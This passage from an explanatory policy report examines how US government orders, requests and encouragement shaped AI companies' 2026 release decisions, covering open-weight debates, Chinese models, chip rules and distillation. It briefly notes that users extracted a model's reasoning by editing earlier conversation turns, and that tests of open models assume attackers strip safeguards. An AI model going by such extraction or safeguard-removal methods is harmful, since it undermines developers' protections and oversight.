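He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expected the attacker to have the advantage, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from common materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. He wanted tests to settle the question before release.

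Mandatory testing could still prevent some open releases. A closed model can pass with the help of filters on its developer's service, but a fair test of an open model would have to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. A law that applied the same danger threshold to both would therefore restrict open models more often. That restriction would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

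The New York Times gave a less favourable account of Anthropic's role. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because limits on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals even if they leave open weights legal. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

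Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, saw an inconsistency, because Anthropic had made the letter's case in June when the government took away its model. Anthropic's June and July positions are closer than that suggests, since in June it asked for a lawful process based on technical evidence, and in July it proposed testing as the basis for one. But in June it also argued that Fable 5 added little danger because other models could do the same things, and developers of open models can often make the same argument.

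### The decision not to ban

The administration had considered sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. After industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. American businesses also had few comparable open models to switch to.

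By early August the White House had completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that developers could submit closed models for review, and that nothing in the framework could be read as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said that restrictions on Chinese models were being negotiated separately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

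The government did not ban Chinese open models that autumn. As of mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou described a narrower approach that combined bans on government purchases with support for American open models and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped them extract its models' reasoning.

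The Commerce Department increased pressure on Chinese developers in November by introducing a rule to tighten their access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. Such a rule can reduce the number of new models available to publish, though it doesn't forbid publishing weights. It might even favour publishing existing models, because a developer short of computing power gives up less by doing so.

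On 20 November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and then had to replace at public expense. It found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the economy and that the United States had no alternative that matched their price and performance. It recommended building one, tracking where Chinese models were used, and penalizing companies that illicitly copy American models.

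### Orders, requests and encouragement

The US measures fall into three groups by how much choice they left a company.

| Kind of influence | Example | Change it can explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The June 2026 directive | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview |
| Request that is hard to refuse | The request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's 13-day limited preview | OpenAI's policy of keeping its best models' weights private |
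| Encouragement that suits a company's interest | The Action Plan and the August 2026 framework | Greater confidence in open releases already planned | OpenAI's and Meta's original decisions to return to open weights |

The directive is the clearest case of government influence among the changes since 2015. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for three days when it received the letter. It withdrew the model within hours, publicly criticised the government's decision, and restored the model the day after the controls ended. Safety, revenue and competition had not changed enough between the letter and the withdrawal to explain it. The government's motive for the directive is less certain than Anthropic's motive for withdrawing the model.

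OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 also ended soon after officials finished their tests. A purely commercial explanation is unlikely because the company gave up sales it wanted and said it disliked the arrangement. Its general release of GPT-5.5 in April is further evidence against that explanation.

Government encouragement is harder to identify as the cause of any change, because a company that already wants to publish will welcome it. OpenAI promised its open model almost four months before the Action Plan. Meta released Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay days after Axios reported that the framework would leave open models alone, but it had almost certainly begun training the model before the July debate. The government's decision removed a risk to Meta's existing plans. In China, Baidu likewise kept its policy through years of official support for open source, then changed it because of DeepSeek's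 success.

Companies also influenced the government. Anthropic chose trusted partners for Mythos Preview eight weeks before Trump's order proposed that developers and officials choose such partners together. Anthropic also worked with several departments while they developed that approach. The companies that lobbied over Chinese models in July helped decide which restrictions the government considered and which it dropped. A developer that later cites government policy as its reason for a release decision may have helped write that policy.

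Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed what officials had asked of them in June, but under the private framework, developers can now discuss a model with the government for weeks before announcing it. If a company then releases the model to a short list of customers, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company or the government chose the limits.
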